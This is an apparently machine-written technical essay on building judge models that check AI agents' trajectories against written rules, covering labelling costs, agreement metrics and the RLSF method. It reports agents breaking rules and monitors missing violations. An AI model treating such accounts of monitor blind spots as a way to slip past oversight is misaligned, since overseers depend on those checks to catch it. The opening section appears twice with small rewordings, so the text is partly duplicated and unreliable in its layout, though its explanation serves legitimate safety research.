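# Reducing human labelling for models that judge agents against written constraints

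## What the judge does and where human labels are spent

An AI agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal. It might be a simulated robot that crosses a room, or a language model that clicks through websites, edits files and runs programs for someone. People usually give an agent rules along with its task, such as a spending limit or a ban on deleting files. A *constraint* is a rule, written in ordinary language, that the agent must not break (many papers call it a "policy"). A *trajectory* is the step-by-step record of what the agent observed and did in one run.

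A *judge* is a trained model that takes a trajectory and a constraint and outputs whether the agent violated the constraint. Papers also call it a cost model, a constraint checker or a guardrail. Developers use judges to block actions before they happen, to audit finished runs, and to supply the penalties an agent learns from. They usually build a judge by collecting many human labels and fitting a model to them. A human label is one person's verdict on a step, a stretch of steps, a whole trajectory or a pair of trajectories. These labels are expensive, largely because of the nature of constraints.

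### One shopping agent, three rules

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a web shopping agent that is told to buy no alcohol, buy at most one cake, and spend no more than $200. The agent completes the shopping but breaks the rules.

Suppose the agent adds a chocolate cake to the basket at step 4, a bottle of wine at step 6, a second cake at step 9, and a set of plates at step 11 that raises the total from $188 to $214. A judge that received only step 6 could still give the right verdict on the alcohol rule. But the second cake is a violation only because of the first, and the plates break the $200 limit only because of what is already in the basket, so the judge needs the whole run.

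Wen and colleagues write that compliance is "not a local property of single steps". It also depends on the setting: buying a bottle of wine is fine on an ordinary shopping site but forbidden in a company's procurement system. The judge therefore takes the constraint as an input alongside the trajectory, rather than relying on a fixed definition of bad behaviour.

Trained judges can miss violations of cumulative rules. The judge that Wen and colleagues built, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, gave the wrong answer on 1,091 of 12,000 test pairs, measured against labels that came mostly from another model. Of those errors, 90.3% were missed violations, often of cumulative or conditional rules. The error rate was 10.0% on trajectories of more than nine steps and 8.4% on shorter ones. The gap is small, but the trajectories averaged only 9.3 actions, so the test provides little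 evidence about very long runs.

### The missing cost function

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, has a standard way of writing down a task with a rule attached: the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. The environment returns a reward and, separately, a cost. The agent should collect as much reward as possible while its expected total cost stays under a limit:

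$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c_t\Big]\le H$$

Here π is the agent's way of choosing actions, R and c are the reward and cost at step t, γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, H is the limit, and 𝔼 is an average over runs.

Ignoring the discount, the cake rule fits this form in two ways. The first is to assign a cost of 1 to every cake and set H to 1. An agent that buys no cake in half of its runs and two in the other half then meets the limit on average, although half of its runs break the rule. The second is to assign a cost of 1 only to the step that adds a second cake, and set H to 0. The agent then meets the limit only if it never breaks the rule. This version requires the state to include the contents of the basket, because the same click has a cost of 0 the first time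 and 1 the second.

Either way, somebody has to supply the costs. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, point out that engineers write a separate cost function for each constraint and need domain knowledge to do so. In their example, a robot must keep away from objects that could damage it, so whoever writes the function has to know all the harmful objects in advance. The alcohol rule has the same problem, because someone has to decide whether cooking wine and liqueur chocolates count. Even the $200 rule, which seems to need only addition, doesn't specify whether the total includes delivery.

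A rule written as a sentence implies a cost function without specifying it. Lou and colleagues describe this as an unknown mapping from each sentence x to a cost function that returns 0 or 1 for every state and action. The agent receives x but not the function. A judge is an attempt to learn that mapping from examples, which raises the question of who labels them.

### Early systems took their answers from a simulator

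In the first systems of this kind, a program provided the labels. Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Structured Language Constraints*, trained agents on constraints phrased in structured language to avoid hand-crafting a reward for every task. A model called the constraint checker determined whether a trajectory had violated the text, and the result became a negative reward for the agent. The checker was trained by supervised learning, which, as Lou and colleagues note, required the ground-truth cost. This is a little circular, because anyone who already has a function that returns the true cost could give it directly to the agent. A learned checker is useful only if it generalises to sentences or situations for which nobody has written such a function.

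Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, took this further by building HazardWorld, a set of grid-world and simulated-robot tasks in which the agent collects objects while obeying a constraint written as a sentence. Some constraints set a budget, as the cake rule does (the agent may cross lava at most five times). Some set a minimum distance from something, and others make a place forbidden after an event, for example forbidding water once the agent has walked on grass. Crowd workers wrote 984 sentences for the grid and 2,381 for the robot.

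Their *constraint interpreter* is a neural network that takes the sentence and the agent's surroundings and produces a mask, which is a grid of zeros and ones marking the cells that contain hazards, and a threshold, which is the number of visits the sentence allows. For rules that depend on past events, the network also keeps a memory of the states the agent has visited. To train it, Yang and colleagues let an agent wander at random, used the simulator's cost specification to work out the correct mask and threshold for each scene, and penalised the network for every cell it got wrong and for the squared error in its threshold. The agent learned its task afterwards, with the interpreter's predictions as its costs.

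Lou and colleagues say this method did not require ground-truth cost, but that is true only of the second stage, since the first stage takes its targets from the cost specification. Even so, Yang and colleagues did not need people to judge trajectories, only to write and check sentences. The simulator labelled the hazards automatically, in any quantity. Yang and colleagues name training the interpreter without explicit labels as future work.

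A real web shop has no cost specification to query, and neither does a company's code repository. There, people have to give the verdicts.

### Four uses of a human label

Annotators use the first labels to develop guidelines. Before they can label a thousand shopping runs, they have to agree on how to label cases like the liqueur chocolates. They do this by labelling some runs and discussing their disagreements. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026), which collected human verdicts on the error reports that judges produce, had three annotators label the same 15 trajectories before dividing up the rest. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding the step at which a failed run went wrong, used 100 trajectories for this kind of calibration.

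Then come the training labels, from which the judge learns. Most of the methods for saving labels aim at these.

Developers also need labels to tune a judge, whether they are choosing between two versions, wording its prompt, or setting the score above which it raises a flag. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges of long computer-use tasks, reserves 162 of its 1,373 items for development and excludes them from the final scores. This is necessary because a judge adjusted to do well on certain items will look better on those items than it is.

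The other 1,211 items are for testing. A project needs a test set even if it trains without human labels, and the rarer the violations, the larger that set must be.

A method's label budget is the sum of all four uses. For example, developers might use 100 labels for guidelines, 350 for tuning, 50 for the judge to learn from and 1,000 for testing, for a total of 1,500.

### Measuring a judge against people

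In this example, which uses invented counts, people have labelled 1,000 shopping runs for the alcohol rule, and a judge has given its own verdict on each.

| | People: violation | People: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the run | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Judge does not flag it | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of trajectories that violate the constraint, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. *Recall* is the share of true violations that the judge flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of the judge's flags that are true violations, here 40 of 100, or 40%.

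Judge and people agree on 930 runs, which sounds excellent. But a "judge" that never flagged anything would agree with them on 950. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. *Hippo* (2026), a work on web agents that improve from their own past runs, gives the formula, which goes back to Cohen in 1960:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The observed agreement p_o is 0.93. The chance agreement p_e is the agreement two labellers would reach if each flagged runs at random at their own rate. Both would flag 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the runs and both would pass 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so p_e is 0.86. Kappa is therefore 0.07 / 0.14 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For the judge that never flags, p_o and p_e are both 0.95, so kappa is 0.

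Precision depends heavily on prevalence, which matters when reading published results. Wen and colleagues balanced their benchmark so that 42.4% of its pairs are violations. With the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on safe runs, the invented judge's precision would rise from 40% to about 90% on that benchmark.

### What one label costs

Most of the time spent labelling a run goes to reading it. *Interlock* (2026), a work on agents for long tasks, reports on 32,370 agent runs with a median of 25 turns, 40 tool calls and about 74,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). That is roughly 55,000 English words, though much of it is program output that a person can skim. The computer-use recordings of Lù and colleagues have a median of 121 steps, each with a screenshot. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's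 account of a study by the AI company Anthropic, reports that the median turn of the company's coding agent takes about 45 seconds, but that the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Looking only at the end of a recording is not enough to judge it. In one recording of a 115-step design job from Lù and colleagues, the agent uses a pentagon instead of the triangle the instruction asked for. The recolouring and export that follow are correct, and the finished file looks complete.

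Annotators for Pisupati and colleagues took about 20 minutes per customer-service run and 30 per data-science run. They only checked errors that a judge had already flagged, which is easier than also searching for unflagged ones. The same paper cites an earlier figure of about two hours per software-repair run. Reviewers for Lù and colleagues took 212.5 hours, or 15 minutes per item, to check 850 labels that the benchmark's construction already implied, and they confirmed all of them. *OSReward* (2026), another benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, took roughly 800 hours of human work, with three people labelling each trajectory.

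The rarer violations are, the more runs people must read to find them. If one run in a hundred has a violation, finding 50 means reading about 5,000 runs, which takes close to 1,700 hours at 20 minutes each. Real rates vary widely. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations raised an alert of moderate severity, many of them deliberate tests. That is fewer than one in ten thousand, although the count leaves out whatever the monitor missed. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested coding agents on everyday instructions and found that they broke 20.8% of the rules that forbade an action or capped a quantity. At that rate, finding 50 violations takes about 240 runs and 80 hours. So whether rarity is the main problem depends on the constraint. It is most severe for serious misconduct, where examples are most wanted.

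Labels also go out of date when constraints change, because each label applies to one trajectory under one constraint. If the shop's owner lowers the limit from $200 to $150, every run that people marked as a violation is still one, but the runs they marked as safe need to be checked again. If the owner instead raises the limit to $250, the safe runs are still safe, but the violations need to be checked again. A new rule, such as one about gift cards, starts with no labels, even on runs that people have already read in full.

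Finally, annotators sometimes disagree with each other. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agent safety, pairs of annotators judged whether an agent had respected the stated authority and safety boundaries throughout a run. They agreed on 128 of 160 trajectories (80%). In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators used a safety criterion written for each case and agreed on 210 of 216 (97%). The trajectories and annotators differed, so the comparison is loose, but I expect much of the gap comes from the wording of the rule.

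## What the judge does and where human labels are spent

An AI agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal. It may be a simulated robot that crosses a room, or a language model that clicks through websites, edits files and runs programs for a user. People usually give an agent rules for its work, such as a spending limit or a ban on deleting files. A *constraint* is one such rule, written in ordinary language, that the agent must not break (many papers call it a "policy"). A *trajectory* is the record of what the agent observed and did at each step of one run.

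A *judge* is a trained model that takes a trajectory and a constraint and outputs whether the agent violated the constraint. Papers also call it a cost model, a constraint checker or a guardrail. Developers use judges to block actions before they happen, to audit finished runs, and to supply the penalties an agent learns from. They usually build a judge by collecting many human labels and fitting a model to them. A human label is one person's verdict on one item, which may be a step, a stretch of steps, a whole trajectory or a pair of trajectories. These labels are expensive, largely because of what a constraint is.

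### One shopping agent, three rules

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a web agent that shops under three constraints. It may buy no alcohol, at most one cake, and nothing that takes the total above $200. The agent completes the shopping but violates the constraints.

Suppose the agent adds a chocolate cake to the basket at step 4, a bottle of wine at step 6, a second cake at step 9, and a set of plates at step 11 that raises the total from $188 to $214. A judge that received only step 6 could still give the right verdict on the alcohol rule. But the second cake is a violation only because of the first, and the plates, which are cheap, break the $200 limit only when added to everything else in the basket. The judge therefore needs the whole run.

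Wen and colleagues write that compliance is "not a local property of single steps". It also depends on the setting, since buying a bottle of wine is fine on an ordinary shopping site but forbidden in a company's procurement system. The judge therefore takes the constraint as an input alongside the trajectory, instead of relying on a fixed definition of bad behaviour.

Trained judges sometimes err on cumulative rules. Wen and colleagues' judge, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, gave the wrong answer on 1,091 of 12,000 test pairs, measured against labels that came mostly from another model. Of those errors, 90.3% were missed violations, often of cumulative or conditional rules. The error rate was 10.0% on trajectories of more than nine steps and 8.4% on shorter ones. The gap is small, but the trajectories averaged only 9.3 actions, so these figures are weak evidence about very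 long runs.

### The missing cost function

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, has a standard way of writing down a task with a rule attached: the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. The environment returns a reward and, separately, a cost. The agent should collect as much reward as possible while its expected total cost stays under a limit:

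$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c_t\Big]\le H$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing actions, $R_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, $H$ is the limit, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over runs.

Ignoring the discount, the cake rule can be written in this form in two ways. The first assigns a cost of 1 to every cake and sets $H$ to 1. An agent that buys no cake in half of its runs and two cakes in the other half then averages exactly one, so it meets the limit even though half of its runs break the rule. The second assigns a cost of 1 only to the step that adds a second cake, and sets $H$ to 0. The average cost can then be zero only if no run breaks the rule. The drawback is that the state has to include the contents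 of the basket, because the same click has a cost of 0 for the first cake and 1 for the second.

Either way, somebody has to supply the costs. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, point out that engineers must define a cost function for each constraint, which requires domain knowledge. In their example, an agent must keep away from objects that could damage it, so whoever writes the function has to know all the harmful objects in advance. Similarly, whoever writes the function for the alcohol rule has to decide whether cooking wine and liqueur chocolates count. Even the seemingly simple $200 rule leaves open whether the total includes delivery.

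When a rule is written as a sentence, its cost function is only implied. Lou and colleagues represent this as an unknown mapping from each sentence to a cost function that returns 0 or 1 for every state and action. The agent receives the sentence but not the function. Training a judge is an attempt to learn that mapping from examples, which raises the question of who labels them.

### Early systems took their answers from a simulator

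Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Structured Language Constraints*, trained agents on constraints phrased in structured language to avoid hand-crafting a reward for every task. A model called the constraint checker determined whether a trajectory had violated the text, and violations gave the agent a negative reward. The checker learned by supervision, and as Lou and colleagues note, it needed the ground-truth cost to do so. This is a little circular, because anyone who already has a function that returns the true cost could train the agent with it directly. A learned checker is useful only if it generalizes to sentences or situations for which nobody has written such a function.

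*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) went further in that direction with HazardWorld, a set of grid-world and simulated-robot tasks in which the agent earns rewards while obeying a constraint written as a sentence. Some sentences set a budget, as the cake rule does (the agent may cross lava, but only up to five times). Others require a minimum distance from something, and others forbid entering a place after an event, such as walking on water after walking on grass. Crowd workers wrote 984 sentences for the grid and 2,381 for the robot.

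Their *constraint interpreter* is a neural network that, in the grid tasks, takes the sentence and the agent's surroundings and outputs a mask and a threshold. The mask is a grid of zeros and ones that marks the cells that contain hazards. The threshold is the number of visits the sentence allows. For rules that depend on past events, the network also keeps a memory of the states the agent has visited. To train it, Yang and colleagues let an agent wander at random, used the simulator's cost specification to work out the correct mask and threshold, and penalised the network for errors in each. The agent learned its task only afterwards, with the interpreter's predictions as its costs.

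The first stage of this method draws its targets from the cost specification, so Lou and colleagues' description of the method as not requiring ground-truth cost is true only of the second stage. The method did not need people to judge trajectories. People wrote and checked sentences, and the simulator labelled the hazards automatically, in any quantity. Yang and colleagues name training the interpreter without explicit labels as future work.

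A real web shop has no such specification to query, and neither does a company's code repository. There, people have to give the verdicts.

### Four uses of a human label

Annotators use the first labels to develop guidelines. Before they can label a thousand shopping runs, they have to agree on how to label borderline cases such as the liqueur chocolates, which they do by labelling some runs and discussing their disagreements. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), which collected human verdicts on judges' error reports, had three annotators label the same 15 trajectories before dividing up the rest. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding the step at which a failed run went wrong, used 100 trajectories for this kind of calibration.

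Then come the training labels, from which the judge learns. Most of the methods for saving labels aim at these.

Developers also need labels to choose between two versions of a judge, to word its prompt, or to set the score above which it raises a flag. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges of long computer-use tasks, reserves 162 of its 1,373 items for development and excludes them from the final scores. This is necessary because a judge's results on the items used to tune it overstate how good it is.

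The other 1,211 items are for testing. A project needs test labels even if it can train without any, and a strong general-purpose model needs testing as much as a small one. Lù and colleagues tried tool-using judges on items that three other models had often got wrong. The best of these judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, rejected 90.0% of the failed runs but accepted only 71.8% of the successful ones.

A method's label budget is the sum of all four uses. A judge that learns from 50 labels uses 1,500 in total if its developers also use 100 for guidelines, 350 for tuning and 1,000 for testing.

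### Measuring a judge against people

Suppose people have labelled whether each of 1,000 shopping runs followed the alcohol rule, and a judge has also given a verdict on each run. The counts in this example are invented.

| | People: violation | People: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the run | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Judge does not flag it | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

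*Prevalence* is the share of trajectories that violate the constraint, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. *Recall* is the share of violations that the judge flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged trajectories that violate the constraint, here 40 of 100, or 40%.

Judge and people agree on 930 runs, which sounds excellent. But a "judge" that never flagged anything would agree with them on 950. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. *Hippo* (2026), a work on agents that improve without further training, gives the formula, which goes back to Cohen in 1960:

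$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.93. The chance agreement $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller flagged runs at random at their own rate. Both would flag 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the runs and both would pass 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so $p_e$ is 0.86. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For the judge that never flags, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.95, so kappa is 0.

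Precision depends heavily on prevalence, which matters when reading published results. Wen and colleagues balanced their benchmark so that 42.4% of its pairs are violations. If the invented judge had the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on safe runs at that prevalence, its precision would rise from 40% to about 90%.

### What one label costs

Most of the work of labelling is reading. In the 32,370 agent runs reported in *Interlock* (2026), a work on agents for long tasks, the median run had 25 turns, 40 tool calls and about 74,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is roughly 55,000 English words, though a person can skim some of them. The computer-use recordings of Lù and colleagues have a median of 121 steps, each with a screenshot. The longest runs are also getting longer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist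 anywhere else*, which covers a study by the AI company Anthropic, reports that Anthropic's coding agent works for a median of about 45 seconds at a stretch, but that the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

A judge cannot rely on the end of a recording alone, because it can miss earlier mistakes. In one recording from Lù and colleagues, a 115-step design job, the agent draws a pentagon instead of the triangle specified in the instruction. It then does the recolouring and export correctly, and the finished file looks complete.

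Annotators for Pisupati and colleagues took about 20 minutes per customer-service run and 30 per data-science run. They only checked errors that a judge had already flagged, which is easier than also searching for unflagged ones. For software-engineering runs, Pisupati and colleagues cite an earlier figure of about two hours. Reviewers for Lù and colleagues spent 212.5 hours, or 15 minutes per item, checking 850 labels that the benchmark's construction already implied, and they changed none. *OSReward* (2026), another benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, took roughly 800 hours of human work, including three-way labelling and later re-checks.

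The rarer violations are, the more runs people must read to find them. If one run in a hundred contains a violation, finding 50 means reading about 5,000 runs, which takes close to 1,700 hours at 20 minutes each. Actual rates vary widely. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations raised an alert of moderate severity, many of them deliberate tests. That is fewer than one in ten thousand, although the count leaves out whatever the monitor missed. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested coding agents on realistic instructions and found that, where a rule forbade an action or capped a quantity, the agents broke it in 20.8% of cases. At that rate, finding 50 violations takes about 240 runs and 80 hours. Whether rarity is the main problem therefore depends on the constraint. It is most severe for serious misconduct,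 where examples are most wanted.

Labels also go out of date when a constraint changes, because each label applies to one trajectory under one constraint. If the shopper lowers the spending limit from $200 to $150, the runs that people marked as violations are still violations, but the runs they marked as safe need to be checked again. If the shopper raises the limit to $250 instead, the safe runs are still safe and the violations need to be checked again. A new rule, such as one about gift cards, starts with no labels, even on runs that people have already read in full.

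Finally, people disagree. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agent safety, pairs of annotators judged whether an agent had respected the stated authority and safety boundaries throughout a run, and they agreed on 128 of 160 trajectories (80%). Two annotators for *LPS-Bench* (2026), who had a safety criterion written for each case, agreed on 210 of 216 (97%). The trajectories and annotators differed, so the comparison is loose, but the wording of the rule probably explains a good part of the gap. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, the two annotators also agreed more on a specific label than on a vague one, with a kappa of 0.792 for "loop" and 0.472 for the catch-all "other".

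High agreement between annotators can also overstate how reliable their labels are. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs with more than 63,000 steps, calls manual annotation alone prohibitively expensive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.78 and 0.94, but some of it may be due to both having started from the same draft.

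People agree least when they have to name the step that caused a run to fail. In *LongRCA Bench*, two annotators who had read the same failed run picked the same step in 40.3% of 310 comparisons, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

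## Learning step-by-step judgments from one verdict on a whole run

People who read the same run can usually agree on whether it broke a clearly worded rule, but they often disagree about which step was at fault. Verdicts on whole runs are therefore easier to collect than labels for individual steps. However, a judge that has to block an action, or penalise an agent for it, must identify the steps at fault. Inferring them from the overall verdict is called *credit assignment*.

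### What the annotator answers

Suppose the shopping agent's run has 12 steps, the only rule is the ban on alcohol, and the agent breaks it at step 6. An annotator could answer any of four questions about the run.

| Question | Answers needed | What they establish |
|---|---|---|
| Did this step break the rule? | 12 | The violation is at step 6 |
| Did anything in this stretch of four steps break it? | 3 | The violation is somewhere in steps 5 to 8 |
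| Did the run break it? | 1 | There is a violation somewhere in the 12 steps |
| Which of these two runs is worse? | 1, after reading two runs | The order of the two runs, but not whether either broke the rule |

Asking for one verdict on a whole run instead of twelve step-by-step judgments cuts the annotator's work by less than a factor of twelve, because the annotator has to read the run either way. The saving is larger for simulated robots, whose runs can have 1,000 steps that mostly look alike.

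A yes-or-no verdict on a whole run is also less informative about individual steps when it is "unsafe". A "safe" verdict means that all 12 steps were safe, while an "unsafe" verdict means only that at least one was bad.

A numerical score carries more information. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, point out that someone who has to score every action may refuse because the work is so tedious, and that users of an interface may grow more negative the more often they are asked. They study agents that receive one number per run, the sum of the hidden scores of its steps. If a run with actions A and B has a total cost of 1, and a run with only A has a total of 0, then B must cost 1. With many runs and some noise, the same subtraction becomes a least-squares estimate:

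$$\hat r=(D^{\top}D+\lambda I)^{-1}D^{\top}V$$

Each row of $D$ counts how often one run visited each state-action pair, $V$ holds the totals, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. For settings with finitely many states, Efroni and colleagues prove that the total reward an agent loses while learning grows only with the square root of the number of runs, so quadrupling the number of runs halves the average loss per run.

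This subtraction does not work on yes-or-no verdicts, because a run with one bottle of wine and a run with three both count as "violated". However, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) note in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* that people give less consistent feedback when they have to supply numbers.

### The trouble with comparisons

Models of what people prefer usually learn from comparisons. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each item a score $C$ and sets the probability that people find item $a$ worse than item $b$ to $\sigma(C_a-C_b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons alone cannot determine the score at which a violation begins. For example, knowing that a run with three cakes is worse than a run with two doesn't show that both break the one-cake rule.

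Safe-RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2024), a method for training chat models, deals with this by combining comparisons with a safe-or-unsafe label for each response, so that a positive score means unsafe. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, so a response that people labelled safe gets a positive score.

In their toy example, a very safe response has a score of $C_1=-0.9$. A second response is also safe, but slightly less so. Each comparison between them pushes the second score, $C_2$, up, and each "safe" label pushes it down. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ labels, the loss is

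$$L(C_2)=-N\log\sigma(C_2-C_1)-K\log\sigma(-C_2)$$

The minimum is at $C_2=0.1$, on the unsafe side, when $N$ is about twice $K$. Five responses are enough to reach that ratio, because $K$ responses form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs.

The result depends on counting each label once. The full Safe-RLHF loss, which Pandit and colleagues also write out, attaches the labels of both responses to every pair. Each comparison that pushes $C_2$ up then comes with a label that pushes it down, so $N$ equals $K$. The minimum moves to the safe value $C_2=C_1/2=-0.45$. The toy example therefore doesn't show a flaw in the loss that Safe-RLHF uses.

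Pandit and colleagues' measurements are better evidence. They trained a judge on 2,500 prompts and responses with yes-or-no labels, then applied it and Safe-RLHF's own cost model to 1,000 responses from the Safe-RLHF chat model. The yes-or-no judge passed 786 responses as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of them. Safe-RLHF's cost model passed only 94, of which the experts confirmed 86, so it must have rejected at least 628 safe responses. The label format may not explain the difference, because the two judges learned from different data, and Pandit and colleagues deliberately included safe responses with alarming words in their training data.

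These were single chat replies. The practical case for yes-or-no labels is stronger for agents, because a comparison requires someone to read two long runs to give one answer.

### How RLSF spreads a verdict over the steps

Chirra and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF), alternates between training a cost model and training an agent. The agent produces runs, and an evaluator labels the ones that contain enough unfamiliar states. The cost model learns from these labels, and the agent then learns from the updated costs.

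The evaluator sees the whole run, then judges it in segments of equal length, which can be as short as one step or as long as the run. A segment is unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expect people to be less consistent when they count unsafe steps or go by their overall impression.

The cost model estimates a probability $p(s,a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its probability of being safe is a product:

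$$p(\text{segment})=\prod_{t} p(s_t,a_t)$$

The obvious way to train the model is to maximise the probability of the evaluator's labels. For an unsafe segment, this means minimising $-\log\big(1-\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)\big)$.

This fails on long segments because the product shrinks towards zero. If an untrained network gives each step a 0.5 probability of being safe, a 1,000-step segment gets a probability of about $10^{-301}$, which single precision rounds to zero. Even at 0.99 per step, the product is only 0.00004. The model then already predicts "unsafe" for the segment, so an "unsafe" label corrects almost nothing and doesn't help identify which step was responsible. If the product is close to 1 instead, the correction becomes enormous. When Chirra and colleagues tried this loss on whole runs, the gradients (the corrections to the network) either vanished or exploded.

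They therefore replace $1-\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$, the probability that *at least one* step is unsafe, with $\prod_t\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)$, the probability that *every* step is unsafe. The second expression is wrong for most segments, but its logarithm is a sum with one term per step, so training becomes ordinary classification in which each step gets its segment's label.

The new loss, called a surrogate loss, is never smaller than the original, because the probability that every step is unsafe can't exceed the probability that at least one is. Reducing the surrogate therefore lowers an upper bound on the original loss. But the two losses can have different minima, and this difference causes the method's errors.

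Take one combination of state and action that occurs $d_g$ times in safe segments and $d_b$ times in unsafe ones. Its share of the surrogate loss is

$$-d_g\log p-d_b\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $d_g/p=d_b/(1-p)$, so the best estimate is

$$p^{*}=\frac{d_g}{d_g+d_b}$$

RLSF assigns a cost of 1 if $p^{*}$ is below one half and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the shopping agent opens the drinks page once in each of ten runs, which the alcohol rule permits. It buys lemonade in four runs and wine in the other six. Opening the page then has $p^{*}=4/10=0.4$, and RLSF wrongly gives it a cost of 1.

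If the labels are free of errors, a single safe run that includes the drinks page proves that opening it is harmless. The original loss could use this evidence, since it reaches zero when every harmless step has a probability of 1 and every wine purchase has a probability of 0. The surrogate instead reduces the evidence to a majority vote, which makes training stable and gives some protection against annotators' mistakes, because one wrong "safe" label is not enough to get a bad step judged harmless.

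The vote also depends on how common unsafe runs are. A step that is equally common in safe and unsafe runs has a $p^{*}$ equal to the share of runs that are safe. If 5% of runs are unsafe, $p^{*}$ is 0.95 and the step passes. If 60% are unsafe, $p^{*}$ is 0.4 and the step counts as unsafe, even if it is harmless. Chirra and colleagues faced the extreme case in their driving tasks, where an untrained driver was so dangerous that any long segment would have been unsafe, and they used labels for single steps instead.

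### Why the errors are one-sided

An unsafe step makes every segment containing it unsafe, so its $d_g$ and $p^{*}$ are both zero and RLSF gives it a cost of 1. The learned cost function therefore misses no unsafe steps, though it can wrongly flag safe ones. Chirra and colleagues prove as a corollary that an agent that keeps its learned cost below the limit also keeps its true cost below the limit.

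The proof needs strong assumptions, including that the labelled data cover every combination of state and action, because the formula for $p^{*}$ is undefined for combinations that never occur in the data. In practice, a neural network estimates $p^{*}$ for the missing combinations, and its estimates can be too high or too low.

The labels must also be correct. If an unsafe step occurs in ten segments and the annotator overlooks it in six, $p^{*}$ is 0.6 and the step is classified as safe. The guarantee is therefore weakest for subtle violations, which people are most likely to miss.

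Finally, the state has to include whatever the rule depends on. If it leaves out the basket and most runs with a cake contain only one, the majority vote marks the second cake as acceptable, just like the first.

False alarms can perpetuate themselves. An agent avoids places that its cost model wrongly marks as unsafe, so it never collects the runs that would correct the mistake. If the model instead underestimates the danger, the agent enters the dangerous place, and new labels can correct the error. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this feedback loop is one reason agents became too cautious when the cost model could learn only from recent labels. In one task they compensated by raising the cost limit, which improved performance, but the guarantee is lost if the increase is larger than the overestimate, whose size isn't known in advance.

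### What RLSF achieved in simulation

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven benchmark tasks with simulated robots and three driving scenarios. A script with access to the true cost function gave all the verdicts, so the results show how the method performs with perfect labels. The table compares RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm for constrained tasks, which received the true costs. The RLSF figures are averages over six training runs, while the PPO-Lagrangian figures come from its best run.

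| Task | One verdict covers | Runs labelled | Reward, RLSF / true costs | Violations, RLSF / true costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d (speed limit) | 1,000 steps | 4,170 | 2,783 / 2,947 | 0.05% / 0.16% of steps |
| Point Circle (stay inside a strip) | 500 steps | 890 | 36.4 / 45.3 | 1.9% / 0.4% of steps |
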